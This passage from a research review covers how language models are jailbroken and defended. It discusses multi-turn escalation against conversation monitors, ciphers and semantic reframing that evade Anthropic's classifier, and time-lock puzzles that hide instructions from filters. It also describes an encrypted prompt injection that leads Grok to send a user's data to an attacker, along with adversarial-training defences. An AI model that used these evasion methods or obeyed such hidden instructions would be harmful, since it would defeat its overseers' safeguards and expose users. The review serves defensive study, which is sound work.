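so a monitor has to judge each message in light of the ones before it. A question about oven temperature is common in any conversation about baking. It is less common from a customer who has just asked for the exact ingredients and quantities of a secret recipe. Suppose the question about ingredients is equally likely from a thief and an ordinary customer, but the question about quantities is then four times as likely from a thief, and the one about the oven six times. The evidence is 0 + 1.4 + 1.8 = 3.2, enough for an alarm, although each question would have scored zero alone. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) likewise argues that a detector has to reason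 over the history of a conversation.

The audit is therefore stronger evidence against scoring messages separately than against conversation monitors in general. The original monitor examines the whole conversation after every message, and its developers reported a 93% success rate on their own benchmark. They hadn't specified how to accumulate evidence, so Pratap and colleagues added the CUSUM rule. Pratap and colleagues also scored half of the audit's records with a scorer that only looks for keywords, which will miss a harmful aim expressed in harmless words, and they did not report results for the two scorers separately. They suggest that the original benchmark split requests into parts that looked more suspicious individually.

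A monitor that reads the whole conversation can still miss a harmful request that a customer splits across separate chats, unless the company links those chats.

### Cisco's tests of commercial models

In July 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that researchers at Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products, had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by gradually steering the conversation around the models' restrictions. This took no more than five turns, each consisting of a message and its answer. According to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, OpenAI's own tests had shown by 2024 that extended questioning could get increasingly dangerous biological guidance from ChatGPT.

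The article also gives success rates of 8% to 88% for 15 models. Those figures match a Cisco study from May 2026 that covered many kinds of harm, including murder and extracting a model's hidden instructions, so they should not be read as success rates for biological weapons.

That study, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), compared single prompts with conversations in which the attacker could adapt. Each of the 15 models received 2,006 single prompts, and together they received 6,986 conversation attacks. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of prompts or conversation attacks that succeeded, for seven of the models.

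| Model | Single prompts | Conversation attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 64% | 29% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

Conversation attacks succeeded more often than single-message attacks on most models, but 26 to 35 percentage points less often on all three Amazon models. Extra messages should not make an attacker less successful with the same request, because the attacker can always stop after one. The two tests must therefore have differed in something else, such as their subjects, techniques or how they counted successes. These differences may also explain part of the increases on other models, so the gap between the columns does not measure the effect of extra messages.

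Conley and Chang report success per attack, which could also make conversations look safer than they are, because the average conversation contained about 4.8 attacks. If those attacks succeeded independently, a rate of 11% per attack would mean at least one success in about 43% of conversations. The real figure is probably lower, since successes tend to cluster in the same conversations.

Grok 4.1 Fast offers the clearest comparison, because it was tested with reasoning on and off while the model and the tests were otherwise the same. Turning on reasoning cut the success rate of attacks spread over a conversation by about half. This fits the idea that a model resists better when it works out what a user wants before answering, although a single model is weak evidence for a general rule.

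Conley and Chang also compared five strategies for conversations. Averaged over all models, role-play did best at 29.9% and gradual escalation did worst at 20.0%. Splitting a request and recombining the answers fell between them. So the strategies that depend most on having several messages did not outperform role-play, which also works in a single prompt. Results varied far more between models, by about 80 to 89 percentage points within each strategy.

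Cisco's researchers chose many of the prompts because they were difficult, and they tested the models without the filters and instructions that a finished product may add, so the rates don't measure how often an ordinary user could jailbreak such a product. Cisco concludes that protection has to come from outside the model, such as from filters and monitoring, and says the findings are meant to inform products like its own AI Defense. An earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models found that attacks spread over a conversation succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts.

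### Defenses built for conversations

Li and colleagues point out that refusal training often uses short exchanges with a single request. A model may then fail to apply that training to a long conversation, which would be another case of mismatched generalization. If so, training on harmful conversations should help.

*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) reviews several ways to defend against harmful requests spread over a conversation. Some developers train a model on examples of safe conversations, or on pairs of better and worse answers. Others train an attacking model and a defending model against each other. According to the review, these methods improve overall resistance, but they can miss risk that builds up early in a conversation, or react so broadly that the model becomes less helpful.

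The strongest result comes from *TRACE*. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason about how a conversation is developing. They collected about 4,000 harmful conversations from five attack methods, 2,400 harmless ones, and another 600 legitimate conversations on sensitive subjects to limit over-refusal. They first trained the model to imitate examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for resisting attacks and for helping with harmless requests.

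Across seven sets of conversation attacks, the average success rate was 74.9% without a defense, 31.4% with the best existing defense and 14.5% with TRACE. Attackers also had to work considerably harder for each success. The test covers one small model, but it is good evidence that a model can learn to resist conversation attacks much better than it does after ordinary safety training.

A separate monitor can protect a model without retraining it, but it needs a threshold for how suspicious a conversation must be before it steps in. *Conf-Guard* (2026) proposes a detector with conformal guarantees, which come from a statistical method for setting such thresholds. In a common version, a developer scores 999 ordinary conversations for suspicion and sets the threshold at the 990th-lowest score. A new ordinary conversation then has at most a 1% chance of scoring above the threshold, provided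 it comes from the same kind of traffic as those 999.

Limiting false alarms does not ensure that the monitor catches attacks. If attacks got the same range of scores as ordinary conversations, this threshold would catch only about 1% of them. The threshold also depends on realistic examples of ordinary use. Some of the harmless conversations in *Conf-Guard* come from a language model told to ask clear, concise questions about a set topic, but real users may wander between subjects or ask about dangerous ones for good reasons.

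None of this shows how attackers would respond to a conversation defense. All seven attack sets that Miah and colleagues used consist of conversations, so their results would not include an attacker who gave up gradual escalation and went back to a single disguised prompt.

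## Why ciphers still work against some systems

Experienced attackers have kept using ciphers, even against heavily defended systems. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) collects 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which use ciphers. Fifteen of the 28 came from Anthropic's bug-bounty program and five from red-teaming organizations. The other eight were published earlier, including the Base64 and Morse code prompts of 2023.

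Of the 20 jailbreaks from the bounty program and the red-teaming organizations, 14 use ciphers, so defenses have probably not made disguised text obsolete. But Zhu and colleagues chose the collection to cover many techniques, so it does not show how often people tried each one. Red-teamers may have tried pretexts far more often than ciphers and failed, or Anthropic may have picked many ciphers because they differ so much from one another.

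Many of the ciphers are also compositional attacks. The researchers label 13 of the 19 as using at least one other mechanism. Nine of those add a persona or planted instructions, like the apprentice's story in Morse code, and the other four disguise the answer as well as the question. A survey could classify the nine as surface obfuscation, which would count against the usual account, or as compositional attacks, which would support it.

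A cipher is useful against Anthropic's classifiers because it can hide the subject of a request, which is mostly what they judge.

### The jailbreak tax

A cipher can get past a filter and still leave the attacker with a poor answer. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this loss and proposed a way to measure it. The loss is hard to measure on harmful questions because few people can check whether instructions for a weapon are correct, and nobody outside the developer knows how well the model would have answered without its safeguards. The researchers therefore made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and then jailbroke the models.

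The researchers instructed some models not to answer and trained others to refuse. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded arithmetic problems to be about bombs or drugs, which triggered the model's own refusals. They also wrote a version about unicorns and magic potions to check that strange wording alone was not causing the mistakes.

The tax is the fraction of the original accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

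jailbreak tax = (accuracy without safeguards − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ accuracy without safeguards

The jailbroken model's accuracy counts only the questions it answers, so refusals do not add to the tax. Llama 3.1 70B solved 93.9% of the school problems before the researchers taught it to refuse them. The tax reached 91% under PAIR's automated rewriting, leaving accuracy at about 8%. An attack that fills the prompt with sample exchanges reduced accuracy very little.

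Attacks written in fluent English, such as PAIR, can also have a high tax. PAIR's rewrites can change or drop parts of the question, the same drift that Huang and colleagues found when they examined lenient judges. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and TAP got answers to more than 99% of the reworded problems, but accuracy fell by as much as 26%.

None of the eight attacks that Nikolić and colleagues tested was a cipher. The closest was translation into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili. They also compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that the jailbreak tax was about the same at all three sizes.

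### More capable models lose less

Zhu and colleagues found the opposite for their 28 jailbreaks. They gave five Claude models multiple-choice questions from five biology tests, with and without each jailbreak, and ran the newest model, Opus 4.6, a second time at maximum thinking effort. The questions were harmless but tested the kind of knowledge and reasoning that a biological attack would need. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

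The table gives accuracy averaged over the five tests. The last column averages the relative loss on each test.

| Model | No jailbreak | Average with a jailbreak | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.7% |

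On all five tests, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking answered more questions correctly under a typical jailbreak than Sonnet 4.5 did without one. An attacker would therefore get more accurate answers from a jailbroken strong model than from a weaker one that refused nothing.

Most of the remaining 7.7% comes from one test, on DNA cloning, where Opus 4.6 lost about a quarter of its accuracy. The average loss on the other four tests was 3.5%. The 7.7% is a rough figure because the cloning scores are all consistent with a 33-question exam, where each question would be worth about three percentage points.

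The two studies can both be right because they tested different attacks. The jailbreaks in the Anthropic study all apply a fixed template, whereas PAIR has a model rewrite the question. A more capable model can decode a cipher because the cipher keeps all the information, but it cannot recover a number that a rewrite has removed from a mathematics problem.

### Why better reading helps the attacker

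To find the source of the losses, Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts from Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 on the test that required the hardest reasoning. How well a model decoded a cipher correlated strongly with how well it then answered (r = 0.793). Opus 4.5 could read four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Part of the correlation probably reflects general ability, since Opus is better than Haiku at both science and decoding.

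Small improvements in decoding can make a large difference when the encoded message is long. Suppose a model must decode each character of a 200-character question separately. If it gets 99% of characters right, it will decode the whole question without a mistake about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). At 99.9%, this rises to 82%. The real gain is smaller because a model can often guess a word despite a wrong letter, but the same cipher still becomes more useful as the model gets better at decoding.

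This extends the effect Yuan and colleagues found in 2023, when GPT-4 answered harmful requests in ciphers that GPT-3.5 could not follow. The stronger Claude models now have almost no difficulty with the simple ciphers of that period, but some elaborate ciphers are still difficult for every model in the study.

The size of the tax matters most for projects with many steps. Suppose an attacker needs ten correct answers, and the model would get all ten right without a jailbreak. If the jailbreak gives each answer an independent 33.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are right is about 2%. At 7.7%, it is about 45%. An attacker could improve both figures by repeating the questions and comparing the answers.

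Performance fell more on questions that require reasoning than on questions that require only memory. Averaged over all the models, the relative loss was 21.8% on the test with the hardest reasoning and 12.0% on a test of biological knowledge. Zhu and colleagues report a 2025 finding by Guo and colleagues that models could translate a cipher accurately and still reason badly when they had to write their reasoning in it.

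Longer jailbreaks also tended to come with larger losses. The rank correlation between the loss and the number of tokens a jailbreak added was 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect match. Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is, did not predict the loss. The longest ciphers tend to repeat the same symbols, which makes them fairly easy for a language model to predict. A perplexity filter may therefore miss some of the most elaborate ciphers. Their length would be easier to detect, since the median jailbreak added about 4,700 tokens.

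Ciphers are much less practical for long tasks in which a model acts as an agent, using tools and assigning work to other agents. An agent that receives a coded instruction normally decodes it once and then works in plain language, which a monitor can read. Zhu and colleagues tried to make a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training stay in cipher throughout its work as an agent. Across five ciphers and four other jailbreaks, its scores on biology tasks fell by an average of 40%. ROT13 lowered the scores by only 1.7%, while Morse code lowered them by 60.7%. Depending on the cipher, the agent also slipped back into plain language in about a quarter to three quarters of its turns.

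The main experiment may understate the tax for the hardest ciphers because it used multiple-choice questions. A model that cannot read a four-option question will still get 25% right by guessing. If its normal accuracy is 80%, it can lose at most about 69% of that accuracy, and a loss of one third means it has lost almost half of its advantage over guessing. Guessing does not provide a similar minimum when someone asks for written instructions.

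The study's handling of refusals works in the other direction. Unlike Nikolić and colleagues, the Anthropic researchers calculated accuracy over all questions, so a refusal counted as a wrong answer. If Haiku 4.5 refused some prompts because they looked suspicious, part of its 33.1% loss came from its safety training rather than confusion.

The experiment also covers only Claude models. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) reports that ciphers weaken the safeguards of newer models from Google and OpenAI as well as Anthropic.

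### What got past the classifier

Zhu and colleagues then tested which jailbreaks could evade the classifier Anthropic was using. They applied each one to 25 harmful biology requests, had the model respond, and counted the exchanges the classifier did not block. The models were Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

Some complex ciphers evaded the classifier in 52% to 92% of exchanges but reduced the model's capability by about a third. The best handmade attack overall was a semantic reframing that gave the request a false official purpose. It evaded the classifier 84% of the time on two of the three models and reduced capability by only 10% to 14%. Most of the other jailbreaks, including many of the ciphers, had evasion rates near zero. An automated search attack did better than both the ciphers and the reframing, with almost no loss of capability, and it fits neither the compositional nor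 the semantic label.

These rates measure evasion, not attack success. If the model refuses, or misreads a cipher and writes something harmless, there is nothing harmful for the classifier to block, but the exchange still counts as an evasion. The distinction matters most for elaborate ciphers, which models misread most often.

A rough upper estimate of useful answers is

share of useful answers ≈ evasion rate × (1 − jailbreak tax)

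This gives about 35% to 61% for the complex ciphers, and 72% to 76% for the reframing on the two models where it worked best. The estimate assumes that the model complied every time the classifier let an exchange through, and that a jailbreak degrades answers to dangerous questions as much as answers to harmless ones.

With only 25 requests, the rates are also imprecise. An observed evasion rate of 84% is compatible with a true rate of about 65% to 94%, and an observed rate of 92% with about 75% to 98%. The data therefore cannot show whether the best cipher or the reframing was harder for the classifier to catch. The difference in capability loss is clearer, with the reframing causing less.

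The results suggest a change in which ciphers work. Strong models can now read Base64 and Morse code easily, but the classifier can recognize them too. The ciphers that still got through were complicated enough to confuse the classifier, and they also confused the model somewhat. But a more capable model can follow a difficult cipher that the classifier still misses.

Zhu and colleagues say that stronger safeguards have forced attackers to develop more complex jailbreaks. That would be displacement from simple ciphers to elaborate ones, with no move toward fluent language. This is plausible, especially since elaborate ciphers take effort that an attacker would otherwise avoid. But attrition could produce the same pattern, if red-teamers always tried both kinds and only the elaborate ones kept working.

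Anthropic's researchers concluded that developers arguing that a system is safe should not count on a jailbreak making the model's answers much worse. The recommendation is sound even if the exact losses in answer quality are uncertain, because at least one attack evades the classifier without a meaningful loss. Anthropic has also released more capable models since Opus 4.6, and they may read the difficult ciphers better.

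### When a filter cannot read what the model can

A classifier that uses less compute will probably always have some trouble with ciphers that a more capable model can read. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves an extreme version of this. It shows that a language model can exist for which no prompt filter much faster than the model is able to distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones.

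Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool from 1996. Such a puzzle takes little time to create but a long time to solve. A standard version starts with a number *N*, the product of two large secret primes *p* and *q*, and asks for

x^(2ᵀ) mod N

which is the remainder after squaring *x* a total of *T* times and dividing by *N*. Someone who does not know the primes has to do the squarings one after another, as far as cryptographers know, and extra computers do not help. The puzzle's creator knows *p* and *q*, and can first reduce the exponent 2ᵀ to its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). If *T* is a billion, the solver needs a billion squarings, while the creator needs only a few thousand multiplications.

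Ball and colleagues hide a harmful instruction behind a puzzle that the model has enough computing time to solve but the filter does not. They hide the puzzle in the random word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt, so the filter cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one. The model solves the puzzle and follows the instruction. A developer could prevent this by giving the filter as much computing time as the model, but the filter would then cost as much to run as the model it protects.

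The theorem proves that a model with this weakness could exist, but it does not show that Claude or GPT has it. The researchers acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. Real ciphers are also much easier to notice than the prompts in the proof. A filter can block a page of strange symbols without decoding it, although it would also block some programmers with a good reason to paste encoded data.

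The proof also covers only filters that work from outside the model, so it does not apply to the probe in Anthropic's newest classifier. Zhu and colleagues describe the classifier they tested as an exchange classifier and report no separate results for a probe, so their experiment does not show how much a probe helps against ciphers.

### Encrypted prompts and code tools

*Zero-click Grok data theft* (August 2026), by the security company Adversa AI, describes attacks on xAI's Grok and Google's Gemini that hide the attacker's instructions with modern encryption. No language model can decode these instructions by itself, so the chatbots can recover them only because they have a tool for running code.

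Only the Gemini attack was a jailbreak. It got the chatbot to produce a passage about an incendiary weapon that Google's filters normally block. The attack on Grok was a prompt injection. When the user asked Grok to summarize a web page, instructions hidden in the page led it to send the user's name, rough location and earlier prompts to the attacker.

Adversa AI reported the problem to xAI on June 3 and could still reproduce it on August 19. Over the same period, the attack became much less successful against Gemini. Adversa AI could not tell whether Google had changed its filters, its model or both. It had not reported the jailbreak to Google, whose disclosure program does not accept jailbreaks.

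The report shows that an encrypted prompt worked at least some of the time on two commercial products in 2026. It gives no success rates, and the company sells a product that it says can stop such attacks. SecurityWeek's article *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) relies on the company's account and describes no independent test. Still, these products could plausibly be easier to attack than some others. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, other models from xAI and Google were far easier to jailbreak than the best from Anthropic and OpenAI.

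Cipher attacks are usually classed as surface obfuscation, an older family of attacks. Encryption changes how an instruction looks but not what it means, and the attack exploits the fact that the rest of the system can decode text that a filter cannot (Wei et al., 2023).

With an ordinary cipher, the model has to decode the request itself, and its mistakes lower the quality of the answer. A decryption tool gets every character right, so even a model that is bad at ciphers can receive a perfect copy of the request. This should eliminate the part of the jailbreak tax that comes from decoding errors. However, nobody has published a measurement of the tax for these attacks, and the encrypted prompt may confuse the model in other ways.

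Ciphers may also work because models trust the output of their tools. Adversa AI argues that the chatbots examined the decrypted text less carefully than a user's message because they treated it as the result of their own work. In the Gemini attack, the decrypted text also misrepresented what it was, which is a form of semantic reframing. The attack therefore combines encryption, a false frame and tool use, and it would count as compositional in most taxonomies.

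It is unclear whether the attack needed encryption. Adversa AI partly acknowledges this, saying that only testing could show whether a weaker encoding would also get past a given filter. To separate the three elements, a researcher would have to send the same instructions in plain text, in Base64 and in encrypted form, each with and without the false frame. If the plain version succeeded as often as the encrypted one when delivered through a tool, the weakness would lie in how the chatbot treats tool output, and the cipher would be incidental.

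A developer could defend against this attack without teaching the model to recognize encrypted text. A classifier could read whatever a tool returns before the model acts on it, since by then the instructions are in plain language. Adversa AI instead recommends limiting what an agent may do after it reads material from an untrusted source, such as by requiring the user's approval before it contacts a new website. Such a limit could have stopped the theft of data from Grok whether or not the hidden instructions were encrypted, but it would not have stopped Gemini from writing about the weapon.

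## What adversarial training carries over to new attacks

Red-teamers can still use ciphers to get models to answer requests they should refuse, so developers can't drop ciphers from their training data. But time spent on ciphers leaves less time for pretexts. The best split depends on how much training against one family of attacks protects against the others. If training on pretexts also teaches a model to refuse ciphered requests, a team can train on whichever family gives the most protection per example. If it doesn't, the team has to cover each family separately.

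### Which changes to train against

Adversarial training has a standard objective:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a harmful request, y is a refusal, and θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. δ is a change to the request, and Δ is the set of changes the developer wants to defend against. The loss is high when the model is unlikely to refuse. The inner step searches Δ for the change that raises the loss the most, and the outer step adjusts θ so that the model refuses despite that change.

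Δ is easy to define for character edits. A 60-character request has 5,640 versions with one character replaced by another from a standard keyboard, and about 15.6 million with two replaced. Even so, a program can always check whether a prompt belongs to the set.

Nobody has an equally clear rule for meaning. In the bakery, Δ should include every question meant to extract the secret lemon cake recipe and leave out ordinary customers' questions, but it is unclear where a question about allergens belongs. The model never learns to handle some pretexts if Δ is too narrow, and learns to refuse customers if it is too wide. A program can't tell whether a prompt belongs in Δ without judging the prompt's purpose, which is what the training is supposed to teach the model to do.

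The inner search also takes a lot of computation. One method, R2D2, searches for optimized suffixes while it trains the model, which adds about 2,566 runs of the model per training step. Continuous adversarial training adds only about 11. It changes the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, to make a harmful answer more likely. But the changed embeddings may not match any real text, let alone a believable pretext.

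### Asking in the past tense

Refusal training can miss harmful requests that are reworded as questions about the past. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had a language model reword 100 harmful requests to ask how people used to do something, with up to 20 rewordings per request. The share of requests that got a harmful answer rose from 1% to 88% for GPT-4o and from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A stricter judge put the rates after rewording at 65% and 25%.

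A model trained with R2D2 on optimized suffixes gave harmful answers to 98% of requests rephrased in the past tense, so the training carried over poorly to this attack. Rephrasing requests as questions about the future worked less well on every model and succeeded for only 5% of requests on Claude.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also compared rewording requests in the past tense with adding optimized suffixes that other researchers had computed on Vicuna. Under the stricter judge, each method succeeded for 47% of requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo. On GPT-4o, the suffixes succeeded for 1% and the past tense for 65%. Successful attacks shifted from garbled to fluent text partly because the suffixes mostly stopped working, but also because rewording worked better on the newer model.

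The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They kept the refusals the same and varied the number of ordinary conversations in the training data. The last column gives the share of 100 harmless but sensitive requests that the model refused.

| Refusals in the training data | Ordinary conversations, approximately | Past-tense attack success | Harmless requests refused |
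|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples were enough to stop this attack, but the model then refused at least a fifth of the harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion took the ordinary conversations from a general collection and did not add harmless questions about sensitive history to match the harmful ones, so the model may have learned to refuse those subjects instead of recognizing the attack. They did not report whether the training helped against any other jailbreak.

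In the 2026 reruns by Fang and colleagues, rewording, which stood out in 2024, had the lowest average success rate of the attack families they discussed.

### Garbled and natural prompts in training

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) explains such failures by separating two sources of error. A developer may not find the worst change to a training example, or the examples may not resemble the requests people send. Most adversarial training addresses the first problem. A request in the past tense is an ordinary sentence that the training data left out, so a better search around the existing examples would not find it.

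To fill this gap, they used a diffusion language model, which learns prompts and answers together, so it can generate many natural prompts likely to lead to a given answer. They kept the 16 most effective prompts for each of 100 harmful requests and combined them with continuous adversarial training. They also trained one model with only the prompts and another with only continuous adversarial training. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on Llama 3 8B, here the share of 100 other harmful requests that got a harmful answer. The last column shows the score on XSTest, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that sound dangerous.

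| Training | Character noise, many tries | Optimized suffix | PAIR | Generated natural prompts | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 99% | 39% | 30% | 98% | 66% |
| Changed embeddings | 0% | 4% | 13% | 88% | 46% |
| Natural prompts | 88% | 20% | 13% | 23% | 54% |
| Both | 0% | 8% | 8% | 32% | 46% |

Training on changed embeddings stopped character-noise attacks from succeeding but barely affected the natural prompts. Training on natural prompts did the reverse. This is good evidence that protection against one kind of attack can barely affect another. However, either kind of training cut the success rate of PAIR's fluent rewrites by more than half.

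If the four attacks count equally, natural prompts' share of successes rose from 37% to 84% after training on changed embeddings, and character noise's share rose from 37% to 61% after training on natural prompts. The attacks were the same in both cases.

The natural prompts in the test came from the same generator as those in the training data, so the fall in attack success from 98% to 23% may overstate the protection against prompts people write. Training on a wider variety of prompts lowered the success rate of these attacks, from 54% with one prompt per request to 22% with 16. The attacks succeeded 61% of the time against a model trained on the 16 least effective prompts per request, compared with 22% against one trained on the 16 most effective.

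Hu and colleagues also prove a limit on the error that comes from using generated prompts. Let ε be the average distance between the generator's prompts and real ones, measured as the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of prompts. If the loss never exceeds M in size, then

| real risk − risk on generated prompts | ≤ 2Mε

However, nobody can measure ε directly, and the bound covers average risk over natural language, while attackers don't choose prompts at random. Hu and colleagues did not test ciphers, but a long cipher is so rare in ordinary text that it could defeat the model every time and hardly affect this average.

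### Combined tactics from real chat logs

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) takes its training data from jailbreaks that people had already tried. The researchers searched two public collections of chatbot conversations and found about 16,900 harmful prompts that had worked on a lightly trained model. GPT-4 then listed the jailbreak tactics in each prompt, and about 5,700 distinct tactics remained after the researchers merged duplicates.

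The average prompt contained about six tactics, compared with fewer than five in prompts from PAIR. Ordinary users were therefore already combining tactics by 2024, with no sign that hardened models had made this necessary. The count depends on GPT-4's labels, which include minor stylistic features such as an opening content warning.

The researchers built WildJailbreak, a training set of 262,000 examples in four groups: plain harmful requests, harmful requests that a model rewrote using two to seven random tactics, plain harmless requests, and harmless requests rewritten to look like jailbreaks. They trained a version of Llama 2 7B on general data plus different parts of this set. The first three columns of the table show the share of harmful prompts that worked, and the last shows the share of harmless lookalikes that the model refused.

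| Safety data | Plain harmful requests | Persona prompts from another collection | New prompts made the same way | Harmless lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 66% | 71% | 1% |
| Plain requests, harmful and harmless | 2% | 44% | 58% | 1% |
| Jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes | 21% | 16% | 3% | 3% |
| Jailbreaks only | 32% | 44% | 1% | 55% |
| All four groups | 3% | 14% | 2% | 2% |

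Training on plain refusals carried over only weakly to jailbreaks, and after training on jailbreaks, the model still answered a fifth of the plain harmful requests. The persona prompts best measure transfer because they came from another source. Training on all four groups cut their success rate from 66% to 14%, a smaller drop than the one from 71% to 2% on prompts made the same way as the training data.

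The harmless lookalikes reduced wrong refusals from 55% to 3%. They also seem to have helped against the persona prompts, perhaps because a model that can't refuse everything unusual has to learn what makes a request harmful. The model with lookalikes probably had more training examples in total, which could explain some of the gain.

None of these comparisons tested training on one tactic at a time, so they can't show whether combinations are better training data than single tactics. They also don't include results for ciphers, many of which a model as small as Llama 2 7B could not have decoded.

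### Training without examples of jailbreaks

If different jailbreaks have a similar effect inside a model, a developer could train against that effect without collecting attacks. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, do this with a method called ReFAT. They start from a signal known as the refusal feature:

r = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

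Yu and colleagues measured this direction at the last token of the user's message, just before the model answers. Optimized suffixes, PAIR, handwritten jailbreaks and one other automated attack all moved the activations away from it. When they artificially restored the signal, most of these attacks stopped working.

In ReFAT, the model trains on harmful requests while the researchers remove the signal some of the time. With r̂ as r scaled to length one, the activation *a* becomes

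a′ = a − (a · r̂) r̂

and the model has to learn to refuse without its most obvious clue. This needs only about half an extra run of the model per training step. The table shows attack success rates on Mistral 7B over 400 requests, with XSTest again in the last column.

| Training | Optimized suffix | PAIR | Handwritten jailbreaks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 64% | 70% | 73% | 92% |
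| Plain refusals | 58% | 43% | 15% | 88% |
| Optimized suffixes (R2D2) | 23% | 40% | 19% | 80% |
| Changed embeddings | 20% | 46% | 10% | 84% |
| ReFAT | 17% | 22% | 7% | 88% |

ReFAT reduced the success of both garbled and fluent attacks, although its training data contained neither. The improvement was smaller on Llama 3, where PAIR's success rate fell from 30% to 12%. On XSTest, models trained with ReFAT refused no more harmless requests than models given ordinary refusal training. However, ReFAT's training data included 150 XSTest examples, so the test may not show how often these models refuse other harmless requests.

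Some of the attacks that still succeeded used suffixes that led the model to answer in Italian or in slang. Yu and colleagues suggest that the harmless examples they used to calculate the refusal signal were too uniform. This would be another case of mismatched generalization, in a method that avoids training on specific attacks.

*Steering Beyond the Support*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, applies the min-max idea entirely to activations. The inner step takes the activations of requests the model refuses and moves them in various directions to simulate a successful jailbreak. The outer step trains a small add-on that pushes these activations back toward refusal and leaves those of harmless requests alone. In tests on three models and six established families of jailbreaks, attack success rates were mostly below 5%. The method needs no examples of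 jailbreaks, but tests on established attacks can't show how well it would work against new ones.

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) test transfer across attack families more directly in *AttentionSwitch*. Their defense strengthens or weakens a fifth of a model's attention heads, the parts that pass information between tokens. In one experiment, they trained it on just 15 plain harmful requests and 15 harmless ones, then ran two attacks that adapted to the defended model. Averaged over five models, the share of optimized suffixes that the model did not reject fell from 30% to 11%. For PAIR's fluent rewrites, it fell from 51% to 18%. Both shares fell by about 64%, so training on plain requests gave similar protection against garbled and fluent attacks. On Llama 3.1 8B, though, the share of PAIR prompts that the model did not reject fell only from 29% to 22%.

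The study's main experiment also included jailbreaks in the training data and tested six attack types absent from that data. Five of the six search for strings of tokens much like the suffixes in the training data. Only PAIR belongs to a clearly different family, so success on these "unseen" attacks is weaker evidence of generalization than it may seem.

### When the attacker adapts during the test

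*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares two ways to make a model treat a reworded harmful request like the plain version. The first trains the model to write the same reasoning and answer that it gives to the plain request. The second trains it to have the same activations as on the plain request at the last few tokens before it starts to reason. Each model trained on about 100 pairs of requests, most of them reworded by PAIR or a similar method.

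Both methods worked well against fixed rewordings. Activation training kept the attack success rate at 4% or less on four of the five models. Shah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against each defended model. These attackers succeeded almost every time on undefended models and almost never on three of the models with activation training. Training on outputs was much less reliable.

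Tests with fixed attacks can favor the method that is weaker against adaptive attackers. In tests of prompt injection on GPT-OSS-20B, fixed attacks in one benchmark succeeded 4% of the time after output training and 30% after activation training. In a separate test with adaptive attackers, attacks succeeded 57% of the time after output training and 37% after activation training.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) had found that output training worked better than activation training against jailbreaks on models without a reasoning stage, while activation training caused almost no extra refusals of harmless requests. Shah and colleagues think reasoning changes the result, because a model trained on safe reasoning may comply once an attacker misdirects that reasoning. Their adaptive attackers started from examples in the style of PAIR and so explored fluent rewordings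 similar to those in the training data. The experiment provides little evidence about an attacker who switches to a cipher.

### Shared or separate weaknesses

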